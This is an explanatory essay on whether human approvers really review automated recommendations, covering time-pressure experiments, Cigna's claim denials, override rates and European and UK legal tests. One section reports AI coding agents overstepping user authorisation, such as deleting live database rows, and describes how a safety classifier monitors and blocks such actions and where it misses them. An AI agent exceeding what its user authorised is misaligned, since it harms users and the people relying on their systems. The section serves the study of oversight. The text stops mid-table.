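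Revealing an adviser's aim may not be enough to stop people following its advice. The book buyers also knew that the chatbot would promote certain products, and could see which ones, but most of them still chose a sponsored book. Perhaps they saw no harm in a sponsored book that appealed to them, or perhaps the political chatbot put people off because it was instructed to hide its aim. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr tested the instructions together, so they can't say which part mattered. They also expect the effect to weaken as people get used to such notices, and point out that a company could describe its instructions misleadingly.

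A disclosure can reduce influence without improving decisions. Suppose a fuller notice had halved the fund chatbot's influence, as the instructions did for the political chatbot. The share of investors choosing the better fund would rise from 34% to about 49% when the chatbot promoted the worse fund, but fall from 87% to about 75% when it promoted the better one. The notice would therefore lead more investors to the better fund overall only if the chatbot promoted the worse fund more than about 45% of the time. If it did so 10% of the time, the notice would lower the overall share choosing the better fund by about 9 points.

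This assumes that people discount good and bad advice equally. They would do better if they could tell the two apart, but that requires evidence about the case as well as information about the adviser. A notice that the contractor earns a fee for each refusal gives the caseworker a reason to open the file, but she also needs time to read it.

Simple checks can catch some bad advice without relying on the approver to be suspicious. Greubel and colleagues propose that a firm should not recommend a product if an equivalent one would leave the client better off whatever happens, unless the firm records a reason specific to that client. In their experiment, a computer could have applied this rule using the fees and the amount invested, and the rule would have blocked every recommendation of the worse fund. Disputed benefits claims rarely allow such a clear comparison, but an office could still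 stop a refusal that says a document is missing when it is in the file.

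## What do time pressure, volume and repetition do to review?

With 60 files in her queue, the caseworker has seven minutes for each. If the office's software gets faster and her queue grows to 600, she has 48 seconds per file in an eight-hour day, or 42 if she takes an hour of breaks. At 250 words a minute, she can read 200 words in 48 seconds, perhaps half a page. Giving every file seven minutes would take 70 hours, or nearly nine working days.

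If the software is still right 92% of the time, 48 of the 600 recommendations are wrong. She could read about 68 files properly in a day, and if she picked them at random, she would come across five or six of the 48.

If the reviewer misses a doctor's letter on page nine of a file, she may have run out of time, been tired late in the afternoon, or stopped looking because the last 200 files were fine. More time per file would let her reach page nine, and a break would help with tiredness. Neither would necessarily help if she has stopped looking, because with rest and plenty of time she can still click through a file she expects to be in order.

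### Decisions against a timer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2023), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, had online participants play doctors treating sick aliens. Participants had to work out the best medicine from each alien's list of symptoms and individual set of rules. The best medicine scored 1, an acceptable but inferior one 0.5, and any other 0. An AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the inferior one 20% and a wrong one 20%, so its average score was 0.70.

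Some participants saw a timer set to the recommended 60 seconds per alien. It turned orange when ten seconds were left and red at zero, but participants could continue after that. A second timer counted down the whole session. In the larger experiment, 316 people worked for 20 minutes, with or without the timers. The first figure in each cell is for people without timers and the second is for people with them.

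| Help from the AI | Seconds per alien | Average score | Gave the AI's answer when it was wrong or inferior |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 86 / 44 | 0.66 / 0.51 | – |
| Advice shown at once | 76 / 41 | 0.77 / 0.74 | 41% / 59% |
| Advice shown after a first answer | 79 / 55 | 0.79 / 0.76 | 36% / 44% |

When the advice appeared immediately, people with timers agreed with poor advice 18 percentage points more often, but their scores hardly fell. People without AI did much worse with timers. Someone who scores 0.51 alone in a hurry can do better by relying on advice that scores 0.70, so much of this extra reliance looks like a reasonable response to time pressure.

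Some of this apparent reliance may just be haste. A hurried person might settle for the inferior medicine even without advice, and would then count as agreeing with the AI whenever it had recommended the same one.

The steady average also leaves out the effect of volume. People with timers got through nearly twice as many aliens, so in 20 minutes they accepted roughly seven poor recommendations instead of two or three.

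In the smaller experiment, 159 people alternated between five-minute shifts with and without timers. Agreement with poor advice was 51% without a timer and 56% with one, a difference that was not statistically significant. Swaroop and colleagues think the difference was small because people who had worked with a timer stayed fast after it was removed. If so, a rushed morning could affect how the caseworker reviews files on a quiet afternoon. But people also get faster with practice, and nobody worked all four shifts without a timer, so the experiment can't separate the effect of practice from that of earlier time pressure.

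The point at which people are short of time also seems to matter. Swaroop and colleagues cite work by Rastogi and colleagues in which having more time helped people move away from an AI's recommendation and use their own knowledge. They also cite experiments by Cao and colleagues in which people answered before seeing the advice, and giving them less time to reconsider usually made them rely on it less. Perhaps hurried people keep the answer they already have, which is the AI's if they saw it first and their own otherwise. This is a conjecture, and the rise from 36% to 44% in the table is slight evidence against it.

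### Who leans on the advice

The effect of advice also depended on the person. Swaroop and colleagues split the participants in half by how often they accepted poor advice. The half a person fell into during the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, with or without timers. With timers, both halves scored higher than people without AI, but only the less reliant half scored higher than the AI alone.

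The scoring partly creates this pattern, because accepting poor advice lowers the score. But the pattern largely held when the researchers sorted people by their first ten minutes and scored them on the last ten.

Another group received advice immediately on some puzzles, after they had given an answer on others, and not at all on the rest. Under time pressure, members who relied more on the advice scored about 55% on hard puzzles when they received it immediately and 70% when they had to answer first. Those who relied on it less did about equally well either way on hard puzzles, but were quicker with immediate advice. Making everybody in an office answer first would slow some people down for little benefit.

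The researchers found this in an exploratory analysis of small groups, so it needs to be replicated. Personality questionnaires didn't reliably predict who would rely on the AI, so an office would have to look at what its caseworkers do. The participants were laypeople solving puzzles with all the information on one screen, whereas a caseworker has to know the entitlement rules and notice when something is missing.

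### 1.2 seconds a claim

In March 2023, ProPublica and The Capitol Forum reported on far quicker reviews at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers. A system called PxDx compared claims with a list of the tests and treatments that Cigna accepted for each illness. Cigna's doctors then signed the refusals in batches. According to internal documents, they refused over 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

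That adds up to 100 hours of work. The same claims would have taken 4,000 hours at the caseworker's 48 seconds a file. One doctor refused 121,000 claims in two months, about 40 hours of work at the average speed. Cigna sent its doctors a monthly scorecard showing how many of these cases they had cleared.

Fifty claims a minute averages 1.2 seconds each, but the average doesn't show whether a doctor glanced at all fifty or spent most of the minute on one. Former employees told ProPublica that the doctors didn't see patient records. If that is right, the doctors lacked the knowledge of the case that Sterz and colleagues call epistemic access, and a slower pace wouldn't have made their reviews much better. The caseworker with 48 seconds at least has a file she can open.

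ProPublica describes a patient whom Cigna refused to reimburse for a $350 vitamin D test. A second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because the patient's records showed no earlier deficiency, although it would have been hard to document one without a test. Seven months after the test, an outside reviewer found it justified. Cigna had estimated that only 5% of people would appeal such refusals. A doctor who signs thousands of them will therefore hear about few of the mistakes, and may come to believe that mistakes are rare.

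In a press release, Cigna (2023) called this account of PxDx inaccurate and said that the process speeds up payments for a small number of relatively low-cost procedures. Becker's Payer Issues' *Cigna hits back on ProPublica report ‘riddled with factual errors’* reports the company's explanation that PxDx covers about 50 services and that Cigna automatically pays claims with the right code. The company says the other claims go to a doctor for individual review, at most 50 at a time.

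Cigna also responded in *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which it filed jointly with patients who are suing it. It calls the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but doesn't give another. It says its doctors look at the procedure, the diagnosis code, the coverage policy and other basic information submitted with the claim, and argues that written policies based on medical evidence let them do this efficiently.

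The software has already compared the code with the policy, so a doctor who repeats that check, which may take only seconds, can catch little except a software fault. A doctor's judgement is most useful when a patient's circumstances don't fit the list, and the doctor would usually need the medical record to see that. Even on Cigna's account, whoever wrote the list seems to have effectively decided most of these refusals.

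In March 2025, a federal judge in California dismissed the patients' claims that Cigna had improperly denied them benefits but let other parts of the case go ahead, as Bloomberg Law's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reported. Some of the patients can still argue that Cigna breached its duty to act in its members' interests and violated California's unfair competition law. They rely on a state rule that, in their words, requires "licensed physicians, not computers" to decide medical necessity, so the remaining case is largely about how Cigna made its decisions.

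No court has yet ruled on how long the doctors took. *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), filed on 24 August, shows that Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages and that lawyers were still questioning witnesses. The two sides proposed 29 October 2026 as the date for the patients to request a class action, and an earlier order set the trial for 30 November 2027. A similar case is under way in Connecticut.

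### One dangerous command among the safe ones

In manual mode, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code asks programmers for permission before it runs commands or changes files, which can mean dozens or hundreds of prompts a day. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls the resulting loss of attention *approval fatigue*. At that time, users accepted 93% of the prompts.

Anthropic later tested whether people would notice a prompt they ought to reject. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour was of interest. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt was replaced with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm, because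 only the text had changed.

The testers rejected the dangerous command in 143 of 1,053 cases, or 13.6%. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its classifier, a program that checks each action before the agent takes it and blocks those it classifies as too risky. The classifier blocked 937, or 89%. Anthropic reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a tester approved, and that testers rejected six that the classifier allowed. The other two numbers in the table follow from the totals.

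| | Classifier blocked it | Classifier allowed it |
|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers would have added very little to the classifier. They stopped six of the 116 commands it let through, so the two together would have caught 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the classifier alone.

The testers also did worse as sessions went on. They rejected about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

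### Tired, or used to it?

The fall from 17% to 5% could be due to fatigue or habit. A person who has seen 50 prompts has both worked longer and seen more harmless prompts in a row than one who has seen five. To separate the two, an experimenter could give some testers a break halfway through. If they recovered, fatigue would be the more likely cause. Another group could see a dangerous command early and find out about it afterwards. If they then stayed alert for the rest of the session, that would suggest habit.

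Some of the fall may have other causes. People who get through 50 prompts may have clicked quickly from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether it placed the dangerous command at random or how many testers met it at each stage. The overall rate of 13.6% is much closer to 17% than to 5%, so probably relatively few testers met the command late, which makes the 5% less certain.

The early figure matters more because testers missed about five in six dangerous commands before a long session could have tired them. Rest and a limit of 20 prompts would not have solved this. The testers may have brought a habit of approving from other software, or they may have seen little reason to read the prompts.

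We can work out when reading a prompt is worth a programmer's time. Let *q* be the probability that a command is dangerous, *c* the probability that reading the prompt reveals this, *L* the time the programmer would lose if the command ran, and *t* the time it takes to read. Reading is worthwhile if

*q* × *c* × *L* > *t*

Suppose reading a command before approving it takes ten seconds and catches nine in ten dangerous commands, and a dangerous command would destroy eight hours of work. Then reading saves time overall only if at least one command in about 2,600 is dangerous. Someone who has approved thousands of prompts without trouble may reasonably guess that the true rate is lower. Reading 100 prompts a day would take about 17 minutes and, on most days, would catch nothing.

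For a tester in someone else's test environment, *L* is close to zero, so reading the prompts is rarely worthwhile except out of conscientiousness. In real work, *L* can be enormous, but other people may bear much of it. If a command deletes a customer database, the customers lose far more than the programmer's eight hours. Skipping the prompts, like avoiding a four-minute override form, can therefore be sensible for the person who clicks but a bad policy for everyone else.

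Habit may also weaken the ability to find errors. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) draws on his own experiments to argue that people rely increasingly on systems that give direct answers. When such a system then gave wrong guidance, this reliance made them worse at detecting even obvious errors. He adds that productivity targets and approval from superiors can make routine acceptance rational. His opinion piece gives no figures, so it doesn't show how large the effect is. If he is right, telling the caseworker to slow down after a year of clicking "confirm" may not be enough.

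### Why people reject plans

Anthropic reports that, in real use, people approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts but reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. So these users are willing to reject what the software proposes.

A plan is easier to judge than a command because it outlines the work before it starts, and the programmer usually has an opinion about what the work should achieve. There are also far fewer plans than commands. A permission prompt interrupts a task already under way to get approval for a single step that may mean little on its own, and the person mostly wants to get back to work. This suggests that people review better when they get fewer requests and have a view on what they are reviewing.

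The two rates alone don't prove this. People may reject plans more often because more plans need changing. If 39% of plans weren't what the user wanted and 3% of commands were unsuitable, someone who checked everything perfectly would produce the same figures. People may also reject a plan because they want something done differently, not because they suspect a mistake. A fair comparison would put equally serious known mistakes into plans and prompts and count how many of them people caught in each.

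We would also expect a 97% approval rate if nearly all commands were safe. Anthropic concedes that most of them probably are, but still takes the rate as a sign that many users approve by reflex. The experiment is much better evidence of that, because everyone in it saw a command they should have rejected.

### How much the experiment proves

The testers had less to lose than a programmer at work, so 13.6% may be too low for people protecting their own projects. They may also have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do damage, in which case approving the command wasn't necessarily careless. But they knew somebody was evaluating them, which should have made them more careful. The command was also clearly dangerous, and a subtler one would presumably have got past even more of them.

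Anthropic doesn't report how often the testers rejected safe commands, so we can't tell how well they distinguished dangerous commands from safe ones. Users in general reject about 3% of prompts. If the testers rejected safe commands at the same rate, they were more than five times as likely to reject a dangerous command early in a session (17% against 3%), so at least some of them were reading the commands. After 50 prompts, they rejected 5% of dangerous commands, so they were hardly distinguishing the two. This comparison is rough because it mixes testers with ordinary users.

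The classifier's 89% needs the same check, since a program that blocked everything would score 100%. In Anthropic's earlier post, the classifier blocked 0.4% of 10,000 actions from employees' ordinary work, but it missed 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. With so few cases, the true miss rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having agreed to it. A user who asks the agent to "clean up" some work hasn't necessarily agreed to have its history overwritten, and the user is the best person to ask about that.

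Anthropic also had a commercial reason to welcome the result, which it published when announcing a product change. That doesn't make the numbers wrong, and small design flaws couldn't explain a gap as wide as 13.6% to 89%. But the company chose to compare the classifier with people who click through prompts in a test environment. In an earlier post, it acknowledged that the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who checks every action carefully.

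Anthropic also examined sessions of real work from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. It had a model rate how harmful the agent's actions were and whether the user had asked for them. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested, such as deleting rows from a live database, occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier. But users chose the mode themselves, and some may have kept manual approval for their riskiest work. Because the sample included only flagged sessions, these percentages don't show how common such harm is in everyday use.

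### The classifier becomes the default

On 14 August 2026, Anthropic made the classifier the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans. In this "auto mode", safe actions go ahead without a prompt. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for another way or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, manual prompts return. On 22 October, Anthropic announced that auto mode would become the default in most of its Claude apps the following week.

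A quarter of interactive sessions already started in a mode that skips the prompts, and 62% of users had at some point turned on that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, the instructions that an agent gives directly to a computer. For these users, the new default adds a check where there was none. But anyone who did read every command loses a check unless they switch back, and the evidence on defaults suggests that many won't.

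The change also moves effective authority. Before, the user was what Baum and Laux call a gate, because no command ran without a click unless the user had allowed it in advance. Now the classifier decides which actions go ahead, using rules that Anthropic wrote and users can partly adjust. The user can still stop the agent, but has to notice the problem unprompted. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves, but they will have little practice if the classifier handles everything else.

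## What do approval records show, and what do regulators accept as proof?

An office that wants to know whether its caseworker really decides will probably start with the log its software already keeps. For each file, the log can record whether she confirmed or overrode the recommendation, how long she had the file open, which documents she opened and what reasons she typed. Her *override rate* is the share of recommendations she rejects or changes. It is easy to collect, and a very low rate looks like a sign of rubber-stamping.

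### One override rate, very different reviewers

An override can correct a mistake or create one. The *hit rate* is the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer rejects, and the *false-alarm rate* is the share of right recommendations that she rejects. Together with the share of recommendations that are wrong, they determine how often she overrides:

override rate = hit rate × share wrong + false-alarm rate × share right

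Suppose the software makes 10,000 recommendations and 200 of them are wrong. A reviewer who rejects exactly those 200 has an override rate of 2%. A reviewer who rejects one recommendation in 50 at random has the same override rate, but only about four of the 200 she rejects are wrong. She approves about 196 wrong recommendations and rejects about 196 correct ones.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations rejected | Right recommendations rejected | Override rate | Wrong decisions after review |
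|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 200 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 2% | 0 |
| Catches half the errors | 100 of 200 | 100 of 9,800 | 2% | 200 |
| Rejects at random | 4 of 200 | 196 of 9,800 | 2% | 392 |
| Confirms everything | 0 of 200 | 0 of 9,800 | 0% | 200 |

The reviewer who overrides at random ends up with almost twice as many wrong decisions as the one who never overrides, and the log shows no difference between her and the perfect reviewer.

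The override rate does put a ceiling on the hit rate. Even if every override is correct, the reviewer can't have caught more errors than she made overrides, so

hit rate ≤ override rate / share wrong

If an audit finds that 8% of the recommendations are wrong and the caseworker overrides 2%, she catches at most a quarter of the errors. The office needs the audit to work this out, because the log doesn't show which recommendations were wrong.

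A change in the override rate can be more informative than its level. Suppose a faulty update raises the share of wrong recommendations from 2% to 10%. The perfect reviewer's override rate also rises to 10%, while the random reviewer's stays at 2%. If the hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same, the override rate rises by eight percentage points multiplied by the difference between them, so a four-point rise would mean that the hit rate is 50 points higher than the false-alarm rate. This is only a rough estimate, because the new errors may be easier or harder to spot than the old ones. But if the override rate doesn't change during a fault that the office later discovers, the reviewers probably weren't catching it.

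### Poland's job centres and Spain's police

From 2014, job centres in Poland used a computer to sort unemployed people into three profiles, based on their answers to a set interview. The profile determined what help they could get. Clerks could change it, but labour ministry figures showed that they did so in fewer than one case in a hundred. AlgorithmWatch, a research group in Berlin, reported in 2019 that clerks lacked time, feared trouble with their supervisors and assumed that the process was objective. The government abandoned the system that year.

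Spanish police use a system called VioGén when a woman reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer fills in a questionnaire, the software calculates how likely further violence is, and the risk level guides how much protection she gets. Officers can raise the level if they think she is in more danger than the score suggests. Eticas, an organisation that audits algorithms, reported in 2022 that officers kept the automatic score in about 95% of cases.

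These rates show that the computer's result nearly always became the official one, but not how many mistakes the officials missed. If 10% of the Polish profiles were wrong, the clerks corrected at most a tenth of those. If only 1% were wrong, they could have corrected nearly all of them. The Spanish figure is just as ambiguous, as is Anthropic's finding that users approved 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts.

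It is also hard to tell how many of the results were wrong. What later happens to an unemployed person doesn't clearly show which of the three profiles was right. Violence after a low score may mean the score was too low, but a high score brings protection, which may prevent the attack that would have confirmed it. And because VioGén's override is for raising scores, the 5% is little evidence about scores that were too high.

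The override rate may even understate the officials' influence, because in both systems an official enters the answers the computer uses to calculate its result. A clerk who thinks someone belongs in a different profile can enter a borderline answer differently, and the log will then record agreement.

### Time, documents and reasons

Logged times are better at showing that a file wasn't read than that it was. A caseworker who had a 40-page file open for four seconds didn't read it, but one who had it open for an hour may have studied it or been away from her desk. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (evidence on openparliament.ca) used the term "quasi-automation" for processes in which somebody looks at an automated decision for three to five seconds so that the organisation can claim a human made it. Such short times are suspicious, although a few claims can be decided that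 quickly.

A list of opened documents has a similar weakness. If the caseworker never opened the doctor's letter, and its contents appeared nowhere else on her screen, it can't have affected her decision. If she did open it, she may have read it, or she may only have clicked through the file because her manager counts unopened documents.

Written reasons come closer to showing what an approver thought, but many offices ask for them only when she overrides the recommendation. A reason can be as short as the Kentucky judges' "flight risk", and software can now draft a whole paragraph for her to sign. A reason is more convincing if it mentions something the recommendation left out, such as a doctor's letter that contradicts the software's estimate of how far the claimant can walk. Even an honest reason may omit what swayed her. Most people who wrote with a slanted AI assistant didn't notice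 the slant, so they could hardly have reported it.

Four seconds, no opened documents and no reason are strong evidence that she formed no view of her own on that file. Seven minutes, every document opened and a detailed reason are weaker evidence of independent judgement, because a caseworker who anchored on the 92% before she opened the file could produce the same record. Logs are therefore better at revealing an empty approval than at establishing a real one, which is awkward for organisations because the law often expects them to do the latter.

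### Why the click matters in law

Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's general data protection law, restricts decisions that software makes about people. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) sets out three conditions for it to apply: there must be a decision, it must rest solely on automated processing, and it must have a legal or similarly significant effect. Refusing someone a social benefit, for example, has a legal effect. A decision that meets all three conditions is lawful only if a law authorises it, it is necessary for a contract with the person, or the person explicitly consents.

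So if the caseworker's involvement counts, the refusal falls outside Article 22. This gives the office a reason to add a click whether or not anyone exercises judgement. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026) object in *Humanwashing* that the vast majority of AI systems probably fall outside the article because a person is involved in some way, and that the public may learn very little about what that person does. The GDPR still gives people some protection in these cases, although *Humanwashing* suggests it gives none. For example, a claimant can still ask for her data, and the office must still handle it fairly, but she loses the specific rules on automated decisions.

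EU data protection authorities anticipated the problem in guidelines adopted in 2017. The Dutch Data Protection Authority's March 2025 draft of *Meaningful Human Intervention* quotes the guidelines' two main warnings. Oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture", and an organisation can't avoid Article 22 by "fabricating human involvement". The guidelines also require the reviewer to consider all the relevant data, but they don't specify how many minutes, opened documents or overrides would be enough.

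If the claimant suspects that nobody read her file, she will have difficulty proving it. The GDPR entitles her to meaningful information about the logic of an automated decision, and Rijo reports that the EU Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that this information must cover the procedure and principles actually applied. But the office can reply that a caseworker made the decision, and the office holds the log that might show otherwise.

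### When a score decides although a person signs

In its SCHUFA judgment of 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice had already examined how far a human decision depended on an automated score. SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores, argued in effect that it only supplied a number and that the bank made the decision. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. The Court of Justice held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. A Dutch government document published by the Eerste Kamer (2025), the upper house of parliament, summarises the ruling more broadly, as meaning that Article 22 applies when the outcome depends mainly on an automatically generated probability, even if a person makes the final decision.

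This brings the legal test closer to what the outcome depends on, and it makes agreement rates relevant. If applicants with poor scores almost never get a loan, that suggests the lender relies heavily on the score, but it doesn't prove it, because a lender who assessed every application independently might reject the same people. The Court also set no percentage at which reliance becomes strong, so a bank that departs from the score in 10% of cases can't be sure whether its reliance counts as strong.

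The legal question also differs from whether the presentation decided for the approver. A bank may have good reason to defer to a score, but it still draws strongly on it. Treating the decision as automated gives the applicant the protections for automated decisions, which seems right, since nobody has looked closely at her case. It doesn't imply that the loan officer was careless.

### Green, amber and red candidates

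On 5 February 2026, Articles 22A to 22D of the UK GDPR replaced the UK's version of Article 22. They allow significant automated decisions more freely, as long as the organisation provides certain safeguards. Stricter conditions apply to sensitive data such as health records, and these would cover most disability claims. Article 22A treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". A parallel provision for law enforcement, *Automated individual decision-making* (2018), uses the same test and adds that anyone applying it must consider how far the decision was reached by profiling.

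The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has applied this test to hiring. Its report of 31 March 2026 draws on discussions with over 30 employers, according to A&O Shearman's *ICO publishes guidance regarding regulatory expectations*. Chambers' *What does the ICO's warning against automated decision-making mean for AI recruitment* quotes the main finding that many employers who use automated recruitment are probably relying on solely automated decisions. Most had thought they were using the tools only for support.

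The ICO's chapter *Meaningful human involvement* describes a hiring manager using a tool that scores each candidate red, amber or green. She can open every candidate's answers and has been trained to review all the scores. In practice, she reads the green candidates first, may look at some of the amber ones, and glances at the red ones before rejecting them. The ICO concludes that she has rubber-stamped the red candidates' rejections, and that these are solely automated decisions even though she clicked on each one.

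The manager has the authority and the information she needs to advance a red candidate. The employer could produce genuine training slides and genuine records of her access rights and clicks. The rejections still fail the test because she didn't consider whether the scores were right.

The case also shows why an overall override rate can mislead. In a hypothetical example without amber candidates, 50 applicants are green and 150 are red. The manager reads all 50 green applications carefully and turns down 20. Her overall override rate is 10% (20 of 200), which looks like active review, but her rate for red candidates is zero. If one in 20 of the red candidates deserved an interview, seven or eight people missed out without anyone reading their answers. An employer would see this only by calculating the rate separately for each colour.

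For this reason, the ICO expects meaningful involvement in the decision about every candidate, not just the successful ones. In its example of good practice, a recruiter with access to other material such as CVs goes through everyone's scores and answers, then decides. The ICO doesn't count the work of the managers and psychologists who helped design the scoring as meaningful involvement, because they did it long before any of these candidates applied.

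An employer with thousands of applicants may find this impossible. The ICO also allows it to accept that the rejections are automated and provide safeguards. Candidates must then get information about the decision and be able to comment on it, contest it and have a person intervene. A rejected candidate may well be better off with these safeguards than with a cursory review by a manager.

About 30 employers are too few to show how common the problem is across the UK, and the ICO doesn't report how many managers skipped candidates or how many candidates they skipped. Still, the findings cast doubt on what organisations report about their own oversight. The ICO's *Update to automated decision making guidance* (2026) cites a government survey of organisations that use AI, in which 84% said they check its outputs, 67% reported significant checking and only 2% reported no oversight. The hiring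 manager's employer could have truthfully reported that it had a checking procedure.

The ICO's general guidance on the new law was apparently still not final in mid-November 2026. The ICO published the draft, *Automated decision-making, including profiling* (2026), on 31 March, and the consultation closed on 29 May, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Information Commissioner's Office closes consultation on guidance on automated decision-making including profiling*. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026), dated 13 November, still lists guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming. A statutory code of practice is also coming, according to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026). The definition in Article 22A is already law, but the ICO's detailed interpretation of it could change.

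### The Dutch regulator's tool

The Dutch regulator published the final version of its tool for human intervention on 23 July 2025, after a consultation on the March draft. Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025) describes the tool as a set of examples and questions to help organisations make human intervention more than symbolic. The tool covers people, technology and design, process, and governance.

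Much of the tool concerns presentation. Under technology and design, the draft has separate headings for the interface, the amount of data, the order in which reviewers see it, and routine. It puts workload and timing under process, and testing and monitoring under governance. In the final version, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*, interfaces should counter automation bias and show data in context, reviewers should have manageable workloads and real authority to override, and organisations should keep monitoring the process, using measures that include override rates.

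The draft gives examples of mistakes a human reviewer could catch. An algorithm might treat an unusually large amount as a sign of fraud when someone has only misplaced a comma, or mark a warehouse worker as underperforming on a day he came in late because of a dentist's appointment. A reviewer can notice this if she has the information and is free to use it. If she has no room to judge which facts matter, the decision may still count as solely automated, according to the draft.

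It also gives an example in which the employer is the obstacle. An intermediary that assesses insurance claims tells its reviewers not to decide in the policyholder's favour too often. The reviewers could read every document and write careful reasons, leaving an excellent log, but the instruction would still distort the outcome. Sterz and colleagues would say that the reviewers lack fitting intentions, which a log of clicks and reading times can't show.

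The Dutch Data Protection Authority has already asked one large public body, the tax authority (Belastingdienst), for proof. The tax authority uses software to select people for closer examination. According to its response, the regulator is concerned that meaningful human intervention doesn't always follow such a selection, or that the tax authority has not yet been able to demonstrate such intervention. Missing evidence is therefore a problem in itself. In a letter of 8 August 2025, the regulator asked for a plan under which being selected as a risk would have significant consequences for people only after meaningful intervention (Dutch Data Protection Authority, 2025).

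The Dutch data protection authority's biggest penalty in this area doesn't settle what counts as meaningful human review. Uber's software had automatically deactivated drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low ratings, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The regulator found these decisions fully automated, so it didn't have to assess the quality of anyone's review. Uber has appealed. *Dutch data regulator fines Uber nearly $1B over driver treatment, account suspensions* (Biçer, 2026) reports that Uber says people are now involved in such decisions. If so, a future dispute could depend on what those people actually do.

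### Automation bias in the AI Act

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act applies to AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk, whether or not a person makes the final decision, so an office can't avoid it by having someone click to approve. Providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or override that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name.

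Awareness is a modest requirement, and it didn't protect the students in the prescribing experiment from faulty alerts. The Act requires providers to declare how accurate the system is, but it doesn't require anyone to show that overseers catch a certain share of errors. A benefits office could therefore have a tested accuracy figure for its software but none for the caseworker who is supposed to correct it.

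Organisations that use high-risk systems must also keep the automatic logs for at least six months, which an auditor could then examine. An amendment that took effect in July 2026 postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as deciding on benefits and screening job applicants, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices.

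### Measured results or procedures?

None of these standards sets a hit rate that a reviewer has to reach. Some do ask for measurements, but mostly of something else.

| Standard | What an organisation has to show about human review | Measured result for the reviewer? |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR Article 22 and the EU guidelines | The review is more than a token gesture | No |
| SCHUFA judgment | The outcome doesn't draw strongly on the score | No threshold, though agreement rates are relevant |
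| UK GDPR Article 22A | Meaningful involvement in each decision | No |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Overseers can understand, override and stop the system | No; the accuracy figure is for the system |
| Dutch tool | Suitable design, workload, authority and monitoring | Override rates, without a pass mark |

The ICO goes a little further in its audit advice, *Human review*. It asks organisations to log overrides with the reasons for them, give reviewers manageable caseloads, and write test plans with a sample size, a target accuracy rate and an acceptable tolerance. The target mainly concerns errors in the system's output. The ICO lists testing the reviewers themselves, through "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information, only as an option. The EDPS (2026), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, offers a checklist for human oversight but says the checklist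 isn't a formal test of compliance.

Regulators have some reason to prefer procedures, because they can check a caseload limit or an override button in an afternoon. To measure a hit rate, someone has to establish which recommendations were wrong, and a fair target would depend on how hard the errors are to spot. Procedures can also remove obstacles to review. A caseworker with 48 seconds per file can't review properly, so an office doesn't need an experiment to justify giving her more time. But the right training and the right screen weren't enough for the hiring manager.

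An early ICO proposal sensibly treated a low override rate as a reason to look closer. According to Data Protection Report's summary, *ICO blog post on AI and solely automated decision making* (2019), organisations should flag reviewers who routinely agree with an AI system and can't show that they genuinely assessed its output, because their decisions may count as solely automated. A reviewer working with very good software will agree with it most of the time, but under this rule she can use other evidence to show that she assessed its output.

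Making the override rate a target would be a mistake. Suppose a regulator required reviewers to override at least 5% of recommendations, in an office where 2% are wrong. The quickest way for an overworked reviewer to comply is to reject one file in 20 at random. Out of 10,000 recommendations, she would correct about 10 of the 200 errors and overturn about 490 correct recommendations. The office would end up with about 680 wrong decisions, compared with 200 if it had no review, and its log would still show that it had met the standard.

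## What happens when the same case is shown in a different way?

A log records what the caseworker did with the screen she saw, but not what she would have done with a different one. The office needs to know both to tell whether the screen decided for her. It can find out by showing the same case in two ways and randomly assigning which caseworkers see each version.

In the simplest version of the test, the office gives many caseworkers the same borderline disability claim, with the same documents, the same written recommendation to refuse and the same seven minutes to decide. A random half see "refuse" already ticked, and the others see "grant" already ticked. Because the split is random, the two groups should be about equally strict and experienced. If they refuse at clearly different rates, the tick caused the difference.

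The same plan works for other features of presentation.

| Feature | What varies at random | What stays the same |
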